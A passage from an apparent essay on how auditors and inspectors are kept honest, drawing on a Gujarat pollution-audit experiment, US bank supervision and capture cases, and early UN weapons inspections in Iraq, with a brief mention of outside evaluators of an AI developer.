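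## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: a randomised test of independence

The Genoese made a stranger reliable by setting the terms of his job, but nobody can rerun their history with different terms. Four economists were able to test different terms for pollution auditors in the western Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator. Half of the factories in the experiment kept auditors of their own choosing, and the other half received auditors who worked on new terms.

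### A market for lenient reports

Gujarat had about 5% of India's population, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulated about 20,000 plants, but its inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. In 1996 the state's High Court therefore ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The dirtiest plants had to use an engineering college or a similar institution. The experiment studied the next class, whose audits were done by private firms and paid for by the plants. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

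The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to have qualified members and renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

None of this changed how auditors found work. A plant could look for a firm that was likely to pass it, so a reputation for leniency brought a firm customers. Lenient firms could also undercut honest ones on price. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to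 $300). At those prices, an auditor could hardly afford to take all the required samples.

This can happen without a bribe. Even the owner of a clean plant has a reason to hire the cheaper firm, because its report will also show compliance. The honest firm therefore loses the business of clean plants as well as polluting ones. Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, many of Gujarat's auditors probably never collected any evidence to suppress.

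By the time of the experiment, hardly anyone defended the audit reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (HKS Case Program, 2016), a group of plant owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme, complaining that the board had never used the audits. The High Court ruled against them in early 2010. Officials thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement. One recalled a gut feeling that some auditors were holding back, "but we had no proof". The board's power to decertify a dishonest auditor was of little use without a second set of measurements to check the auditor's against.

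### Changing the auditors' terms

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the treatment group and 240 to the control group. Control plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The researchers changed four things for the treatment plants.

Each plant had to use an auditor chosen by lot. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, so the plant had no say over the amount. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same points in the plant and by the same methods, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not where the technicians would go. The colleges themselves audited only the dirtiest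 class of plants, so they were not competing with the auditors for customers.

The fourth change, made in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the researchers did not pass the results to the board. The researchers then had a true figure to compare with the reported one in both groups.

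### How much the reports hid

The gap at the control plants was widest for suspended particulate matter, the fine solids in boiler smoke. Auditors reported 7% of the particulate readings as above the legal limit, but when the colleges measured again, 59% were above it. Auditors also reported 73% of readings as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

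Readings could honestly cluster just below a limit if plants cleaned up only enough to pass, or if the regulator set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. The repeat measurements would then have clustered in the same place, but they did not. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who writes down a figure just below the limit without measuring conceals the worst plants and deprives the cleanest ones of credit.

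Across all pollutants, the paper's estimates imply the following shares. The treatment column comes from adding its regression coefficients, so those figures are approximate.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, on re-measurement | 44% | about 38% |
| Readings above the limit, as auditors reported them | about 16% | about 33% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

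The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never invented a violation, the chance that a violation at an audited plant reached the board, which is part of the multiplication set out earlier, rose from about 0.35 to about 0.86. Some misreporting continued. Treatment auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

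This change came from the new rules rather than from more honest auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked for treatment and control plants at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm and found that those for treatment plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit than those for control plants. A smaller comparison that also used the repeat measurements found a difference in the same direction, but with less statistical certainty. Kofman and Lawarree modelled auditors as either honest or dishonest, but in Gujarat the same firm could be fairly honest at one plant and lenient at another, depending on who had chosen it and whether anyone might check its work.

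### Less pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants

Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audit visit, the researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. At plants whose effluent received no further treatment elsewhere, one standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations in that pollutant would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

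A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. Capping readings at the 99th percentile shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's pattern of enforcement explains why. When its inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An accurate report therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit but could shut down a very dirty one, and the fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The auditors' new independence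 reduced pollution where the board was likely to act on their reports.

The researchers estimated the reform's extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at about $7,300 per plant. They call these estimates tentative, and they had only incomplete figures for what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Limits of the experiment

The four changes were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each separately. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to control plants, just as pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Treatment auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more, and an auditor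 whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money.

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors could have won business by being lenient, which would have worked against the random checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the price at its old level, the fee would not have covered the cost of sampling. An assigned auditor who was paid well but did not fear checks could still have taken a side payment. A government that copies only the cheapest part therefore has no good reason to expect the same results.

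Two features of the setting also helped. First, technicians can resample a chemical concentration at the same pipe within days, at modest cost. Pollution varies, but many repeat readings will expose an auditor who always reports less than the technicians find. Second, the regulator actively punished polluters. In the year before the study, the board had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the sampled plants at least once. If plants had known that the board never punished anyone, they might have carried on polluting despite honest audits.

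The experiment also lasted only two years. The authors acknowledge that over a longer period, the technicians who checked the auditors might begin to collude with them. Juvenal's problem would then apply to the technicians, who would need monitors of their own.

### Why extra inspections achieved little

A regulator that distrusts private auditors could instead send its own staff more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of this approach that ran alongside the audit experiment. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at a treatment group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

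The extra visits were assigned at random, and most went to the wrong plants. When the board chose where to send inspectors, it used what it knew or suspected about each plant. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. Since the board saved its severe penalties for extreme violators, a random visit to a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to lead to any consequence the owner feared.

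To separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of how targets are chosen, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the board directs its inspectors and fitted it to the experimental data. In their simulations, inspections targeted by the board reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the trial.

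Assigning auditors to plants at random ended the auditors' dependence on their customers, and nothing useful was lost. In the other experiment, choosing plants to inspect at random wasted effort because it ignored what the board knew about which ones were dirty. An official who chooses which plants to visit can spare some of them, but the board seems to have used its discretion mostly to pursue heavy polluters. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information and help inspectors decide where to go.

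### What Gujarat adopted

Gujarat did adopt the reform. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped pay for the study, reports in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that the board approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015 that cited the study. The new rules provided for random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecking of their work. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, lists random assignment and double-checking among the features the pilot had tested.

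Both organisations have an interest in showing that their research changed policy, though it is easy enough to check that new rules exist. It is harder to tell whether the rules work as well as the trial did, and the measured results stop in 2011. During the trial, the researchers drew the lots, raised the money for the central pool and organised the checks, and none of the factories were their customers. A permanent scheme needs somebody to do all this every year, under pressure from plants that would prefer a lenient auditor.

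### Judgements that nobody can re-measure

Most audits do not produce a chemical measurement. A financial auditor has to judge whether a loan will be repaid or what an asset without a ready market is worth, and two honest experts may disagree. A second opinion can differ from the first without showing which one is wrong.

Enron, the Texas energy company, chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen. The fees came to about $52 million in 2000, and more than half was for consulting and other non-audit work. Early in 2001, Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. One case cannot prove that the fees made Andersen lenient, and Enron's managers also hid facts from the firm.

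In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which placed the auditors of listed companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, and that Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would have been a weak remedy. Plants there already had to change audit firms after three years, but they also chose the next firm, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

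Credit ratings offer some evidence on how payment affects judgements. A rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay, and the borrower often pays for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Neither study assigned the payer at random, so their evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat. Griffin and Tang's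 method suggests a substitute for re-measurement, which is to compare judgements with later outcomes, but those outcomes may become known only after investors have lost their money.

A regulator could use parts of the Gujarat package without a second measurement. It can assign an accountant at random and pay him from a common fund even if nobody can check whether his opinion is accurate. But it would lose the random checks and the pay for accuracy, which the researchers thought necessary to stop auditors from keeping the fee without doing the work or taking side payments.

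Auditors may also be biased without knowing it. Bazerman and his co-authors, whose work Duflo and colleagues discuss, argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results show that incentives can overcome the temptation to falsify a number or skip a test. They are weaker evidence that incentives would correct an accountant who sincerely comes to see a doubtful loan as his client does, since he doesn't think he has anything to hide.

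Yearly lotteries would also be expensive in finance, because an auditor needs a long time to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments would help auditors understand more but would increase the risk of capture.

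## Bank examiners who work inside the banks

American bank supervisors assign people to a firm for far longer than Gujarat's regulator did. At the largest banks, teams of government examiners have desks on the premises and study the same firm all year. Anthropic, the AI developer, is admitting outside evaluators and has compared them to these examiners. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, but it can sometimes switch to another regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007 after its existing regulators had begun to question its property appraisals and riskier loans.

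### From a concern to an order

A bank's charter determines who examines it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. State authorities supervise state-chartered banks together with the Federal Reserve (the Fed) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Fed also supervises the parent companies, so a big banking group usually has staff from more than one agency on site. The New York Fed (2014), the regional Reserve Bank that covers Wall Street, described dedicated teams of 12 to 40 people, depending on the size of the firm. Some team members learn how the bank makes its money, while others specialise in a risk such as bad loans or breaches of the law.

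The law requires banks to hand over any information or document that the New York Fed requests, and examiners can read loan files, internal audits and board papers and question the staff. In return, examiners must keep what they learn secret, so depositors never see their reports. One reason for the secrecy is that news of a problem could start a run on the bank.

An examiner who finds a weakness discusses it with the team and its leader, and officials elsewhere in the agency may review the finding. If they agree, the agency writes to the bank. The Fed calls such a finding a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank must propose a remedy, and the finding stays open until supervisors are satisfied that the remedy works.

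Examiners also grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall grade. The system is called CAMELS, after the initials of the six headings. A poor grade raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from opening branches or buying another bank. If the bank still does not fix its problems, supervisors can ask its board to sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal commitment to fix them. Beyond that, they can issue a cease-and-desist order, remove senior managers or end the bank's deposit insurance, which would put most banks out of business.

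### The thrifts that lost their supervisors

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) examines a case in which a regulator accidentally came close to ending supervision, something no regulator would do as an experiment. The paper studies savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The one responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, at a few months' notice, mainly because Dallas had better flights. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had almost 500 thrifts to supervise between them.

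Thrift oversight separated two jobs that resident teams now combine. Examiners checked the books against the rules but had no power to question what a loan was worth. Supervisors judged the loans and the managers and told boards what to correct. The district lost most of its supervisors, the people who could recognise a bad loan and do something about it. The examiners worked for a different office and mostly stayed, but the number of examinations still fell by 28%, and many were cut from several days to less than one.

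Congress had recently allowed thrifts to put more money into commercial property and construction, which few of their managers understood. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules. After the move, the district's thrifts raised the share of their assets in risky property by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more than the others did, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital looked slightly better than that of other thrifts, but only because they relied more on accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to the rest.

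By the mid-1980s, tangible net worth across the thrift industry averaged less than 1% of assets, so a typical thrift that had moved 7% of its assets into risky property could become insolvent by losing a seventh of that money.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, causing about 24 more failures and costing the insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They call the calculation naive because it assumes the link between risk and failure was the same in this district as in others. They also found that supervisors closed insolvent thrifts later in this district than elsewhere, and that each failure cost the fund more relative to the thrift's size.

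The falling price of oil could explain some of the risk-taking in Texas and Louisiana, which depended on oil. It is less likely to explain why thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the district, which faced the same local economy but had different supervisors from the thrifts, showed no comparable change. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of inspections, and the increase in risk-taking stopped when they arrived.

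This is strong evidence that supervision restrained these thrifts, but they lost nearly all of their supervision when they had almost nothing to lose and new ways to gamble. Evidence on smaller differences in supervision points the same way. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compares similar banks, some of which get more attention from supervisors because they are among the largest in their Fed district. The closely watched banks hold safer loans, but they grow as fast and are as profitable as the others. Supervision may also benefit shareholders. Bisetti (2023) found that when a policy reduced the Fed's supervision of some banks, the ratio of their equity's market value to its book value fell by 7% relative to other banks.

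### Two examiners of the same bank

If supervision matters, so does the strictness of the supervisor. Simply comparing ratings from strict and lenient agencies would be misleading, because weak banks may seek out a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using a rotation that doesn't depend on a bank's condition. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months, so that no bank has to host both in the same year.

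Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. They issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of those that took a bank to grade 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks responded to federal examiners by holding more capital and reporting more bad loans, but they did not slow their lending. Some began adjusting their books about six months before federal examiners were due.

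None of this shows which side was right, and federal examiners may have been too harsh. But bank failures were more common in states where the gap was wide, and banks that the two sides had graded very differently were more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues think this suggests that lenient examiners delayed corrections, though they acknowledge that these are correlations.

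To find the reason, they compared states by local economic conditions, the state agency's resources and the likelihood of corruption.

| Possible reason for leniency | What they measured | Effect on the gap between federal and state ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the local economy | Higher unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Concern for the local economy | Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
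| Lack of skill | Less of the budget spent on training | About 10% wider |
| Lack of skill | Fewer examiners later hired by financial firms | About 25% wider |
| Lack of staff | Fewer examiners per bank | No clear effect |
| Corruption | Convictions of officials and rankings of state integrity | No clear effect |

(The percentages are for a change of one standard deviation.)

States whose examiners moved into finance more often were stricter, which gives no support to the common theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. Agarwal and colleagues take such moves as a sign of ability. But their measure comes from online CVs and can't separate ability from ambition, so job-hunting could still have an effect that the measure hides. They had also changed their minds, since the abstract of an earlier version of the paper named capture by the industry as part of the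 explanation.

The strongest result is that state examiners are more lenient where unemployment is high. An examiner who hesitates to downgrade the main lender in a struggling town is probably worried about the town, and banning gifts or later jobs won't change that. This pattern also means that examiners become more lenient when loans are going bad, which is when strictness matters most. However, the study covered mostly small banks, and its examiners were visitors. Examiners stationed permanently at a Wall Street firm face other pressures.

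### Capture through daily contact

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why the Fed's supervisors had not seen it coming. Beim could question anyone about anything, provided his report stayed secret. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, later described what he found in 2009. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. Managers insisted on consensus, and successive layers of review weakened examiners' findings before they reached a bank. Staff who managed the relationship with a bank tried to control which specialists could examine it.

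One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, but he refused. He recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some might be disruptive, and assessing employees on their willingness to contradict their managers. Beim said that Dudley thanked him for the report and never raised it with him again. In 2011, a commission investigating the crisis released the report along with hundreds of other documents.

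In October of that year the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. It dismissed her after less than seven months. She had taped about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in September 2014.

Many of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012. Santander, a Spanish bank, needed to show regulators that it had enough capital. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, thought the deal "legal but shady". Segarra noticed a clause that seemed to require that the Fed not object. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only there for Goldman's benefit, the Fed's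 team did not press the point. Afterwards, one examiner worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future.

His worry shows how daily contact can influence even an examiner who isn't thinking about a bribe or a job. Although the bank has to answer any question, the examiner has to know what to ask. Goldman itself had told the Fed about the Santander deal. An examiner who relies on such tips has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the people who provide them. Beim also pointed to people's ordinary wish to get along with those they see every day.

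But capture does not explain everything on the tapes. The Fed's general counsel had warned Silva against claiming powers the Fed didn't have. A supervisor who cannot name a broken rule probably should not block a lawful deal. Segarra thought Silva spent too much time on whether Goldman "should" have done the deal and too little on whether it had done the required money-laundering checks.

By her account, she was dismissed over a different finding, her conclusion that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. In a 40-minute meeting, her boss tried to persuade her to change it. She offered to let her superiors overrule her after she submitted it, but she would not withdraw it. She was dismissed a week later and sued. A judge threw out the case because the law she had relied on did not fit the facts, without deciding whether her account was true.

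The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed her only for her performance. It said that she had never worked as an examiner, that she had asked for $7 million to settle, and that colleagues had taken her concern seriously and reported it to their superiors. According to ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*, Dudley told the Senate that a committee comparing practices across banks had "fully vetted" her finding and that examiners' views must be "fact based". Goldman reportedly tightened one of its conflict-of-interest rules soon after the recordings came out, limiting its employees' trading in individual stocks and bonds.

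Segarra chose what to record and had a lawsuit to win, so the tapes cannot settle whether she was right about Goldman's policy. They are stronger evidence about the Fed's habits, because Beim had described the same habits two years before she arrived, based on interviews with dozens of other employees. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* argues that Beim treated capture as a management problem and ignored its causes, and that giving regulators more power will produce more capture. That may be too pessimistic, given what happened to the thrifts when their supervisors left, but it is reasonable to doubt that a new appraisal form would make examiners more willing to challenge banks.

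### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

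Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at the San Francisco Fed had seen many of its weaknesses before it failed in March 2023. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the internal inquiry, published that April as the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 supervisors had issued six findings on how it prepared for a sudden loss of deposits. In May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and in November they criticised its model of interest-rate risk. The bank had earlier responded to an alarming result from that model by changing the model's assumptions instead of its bond holdings.

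The supervisors could see the problems, and they reported them to the bank. Of the four steps set out earlier, the clearest failure was at the last. In the summer of 2022 the supervisors lowered the bank's ratings and began to draft a memorandum of understanding, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed more than seven months later. They also planned to lower the bank's grade for interest-rate risk but ran out of time. Staff told the inquiry that in recent years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

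Yet a faster memorandum might not have saved the bank, because by the summer of 2022 its bonds had already lost much of their value. An order would have had to come a year or so earlier, when supervisors still gave the bank satisfactory ratings despite their own findings. They had recorded the individual faults but had not recognised how dangerous they were in combination. Barr's review also criticises this misjudgement, and attributes part of the delay to rules the Fed had relaxed after Congress changed the law in 2018.

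The Fed was judging itself, and Michelle Bowman, another member of its board, complained that her colleagues had no chance to contribute before Barr published. But the main facts are hard to dispute because the findings and their dates are in the Fed's own letters to the bank. These facts give little sign that examiners had grown too friendly with bankers. The bank had moved to a larger supervisory team only in 2021, and that team was more critical than the previous one. Procedure and caution further up the organisation delayed it, much as Beim had described in New York.

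### Rotation, distance and second opinions

The most common protection against capture is to rotate examiners between banks. The New York Fed says that it regularly rotates its staff, and ProPublica reports that examiners typically change banks every few years. With each move, the supervisor loses some knowledge of how a particular bank works and whom to ask. The supervisors who went to Texas in 1986 knew nothing about the thrifts they inspected, and they still stopped the extra risk. Kandrac and Schlusche suggest that they might have achieved more with local knowledge. A newcomer can spot a half-built housing estate much more easily than a flaw in a global bank's trading models, so the loss of knowledge probably matters more at the firms with resident teams.

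Rotation between agencies has a different drawback. State and federal examiners used to oversee the same state-chartered banks at once, then began to take turns. This saved effort, but it also left each bank without the stricter examiner for a year or more. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision had not changed. After the rotation began, the state-chartered banks received better grades and reported fewer bad loans, and their costs fell slightly.

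Cooling-off periods restrict examiners' future jobs. A 2004 law bars a senior examiner of a bank from working for it for a year after leaving the agency, and in 2016 the Fed extended the ban to more of its senior supervisory staff. A longer or wider ban would make it harder to recruit people with valuable skills, and if Agarwal and colleagues are right about ability, those people make strict examiners. The ban also leaves other risks, such as leaks to former examiners. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner working at Goldman obtained confidential documents about a Goldman client from a friend still at the Fed. Goldman paid New York State's regulator $50 million over the leak.

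Examiners could also work from their own offices and visit the bank when they need to. They did much of their work remotely during the Covid pandemic, starting in March 2020, but it is hard to learn much about capture from that period because the pandemic affected every bank at once and government aid held down losses. Examiners find it easier to be blunt from a distance, but they miss the chance remarks and details, such as an empty desk, that help them decide what to ask about next.

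Having a second team review findings guards against a resident team that has become too comfortable with a bank, because the reviewers do not see the bankers every day and can compare one bank with another. The Fed has used review committees for its largest banks since the crisis. But these committees can block a sound finding as easily as a weak one. Segarra's finding was dropped after it went to such a committee, and the need for wide agreement helped to delay action against Silicon Valley Bank. An agency could reduce the harm by letting examiners issue a finding at once and requiring reviewers to give written reasons if they later withdraw it. Segarra had offered to work on roughly those terms.

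### A narrower brief since 2025

Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in June 2025. She thinks supervisors have spent too much time on banks' procedures and paperwork and too little on the financial risks that make banks fail. The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives her view some support, since supervisors had 31 findings against the bank and still did not reach the right conclusion about its bonds and deposits. In November 2025 the Fed published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and to reserve formal findings for problems that could seriously harm a bank's condition. The OCC and the FDIC had proposed a similar threshold in October.

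The Fed and the OCC also stopped examining banks for "reputational risk" in 2025. Banks had complained that examiners used this vague idea to press them to drop lawful customers. Reputational risk was one of the few grounds on which an examiner like Silva could question a deal that was legal but looked bad. In November 2025, the Fed completed a change to its ratings that lets a large bank's parent company keep its "well managed" status with one deficient grade out of three. Silicon Valley Bank's parent received a deficient grade for governance in August 2022.

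The number of supervisors is falling as well. Bowman announced in October 2025 that the Fed's supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. This is a much smaller loss than the one in Little Rock, because most of the Fed's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks. Under the new principles, the Fed's examiners should also rely as far as possible on other agencies' work. That avoids duplication, but the ratings gap that Agarwal and colleagues found is a reason for caution when the other agency is a state regulator. In January 2026 the OCC dropped its fixed list of examination tasks for smaller banks and left more to examiners' judgement.

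Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, has argued publicly against weakening supervision. He and Bowman disagree mainly about when an examiner should be able to insist on a change. Poor risk management is often visible before any loss, while a bank can still correct it cheaply, but the examiner can seldom prove then that it will do serious financial harm. If examiners wait for proof, they will issue fewer pointless findings but catch some real problems too late. It will take a long time to learn from bank failures which effect is larger. The thrifts supervised from Little Rock began to take more risk within months of the move, but many of the resulting failures came years later.

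## Weapons inspectors in Iraq

Weapons inspectors depend on the consent of the government they inspect or on pressure from other governments. No higher authority can punish a government for turning them away, as regulators can punish an American bank by ending its deposit insurance if it refuses to open its files to examiners. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq relied mainly on the government's consent and missed a large secret weapons programme. After 1991, they had the backing of the United Nations Security Council, and they found and destroyed much of the arsenal. In 2003 they reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway.

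### A true report about the declared sites

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. Each country declares what it has and where, and inspectors count and measure the material to make sure none is missing. The IAEA also had the right to ask to inspect other places, but before 1991 it did not use that right to look for undeclared sites.

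Iraq's declared facilities were all at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. They took up little more than a quarter of the centre, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the agency's inspection team. Inspectors came twice a year and found the declared material in place. But Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors had never visited. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

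The IAEA's clean reports were therefore true, but they covered less than many readers supposed. As the Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains, the agency could judge whether a country's declaration was correct but not whether it was complete. Even the declared material was less secure than it looked. Iraq admitted in 1995 that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that the inspectors were checking. The inspectors' visits were six months apart, which gave Iraq time to attempt this between them.

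In 1997, after years of negotiation, the IAEA's member states approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a country can add to its existing agreement with the agency. A country that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal past enrichment.

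The protocol is voluntary, and it does not let inspectors search a country at will. The IAEA now words its conclusions according to how much access it has had. According to the 2022 edition of Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, a survey of countries without nuclear weapons, the agency had concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. It was still checking for undeclared activities in 59 others. For 44 countries without the protocol, it concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

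### What made Iraq yield

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council would keep an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq did so. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), of the rest. Inspectors could now go to undeclared sites and seize documents, and governments gave them intelligence.

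The first nuclear team reached Tuwaitha in May and found that coalition bombing had wrecked it. Someone had since damaged some buildings further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work. Iraq claimed to make transformers at Tarmiya, but the inspectors noticed that the site had needed far too much electricity for that. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for separating uranium isotopes, as the United States had done in its Second World War bomb project.

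In June a second team followed the magnets to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days. By the time it got in, the equipment was gone. The inspectors then went to another camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. A high-level UN delegation failed to get a full declaration. But the evidence was now overwhelming, and governments were discussing tighter sanctions. The Security Council set a deadline, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes.

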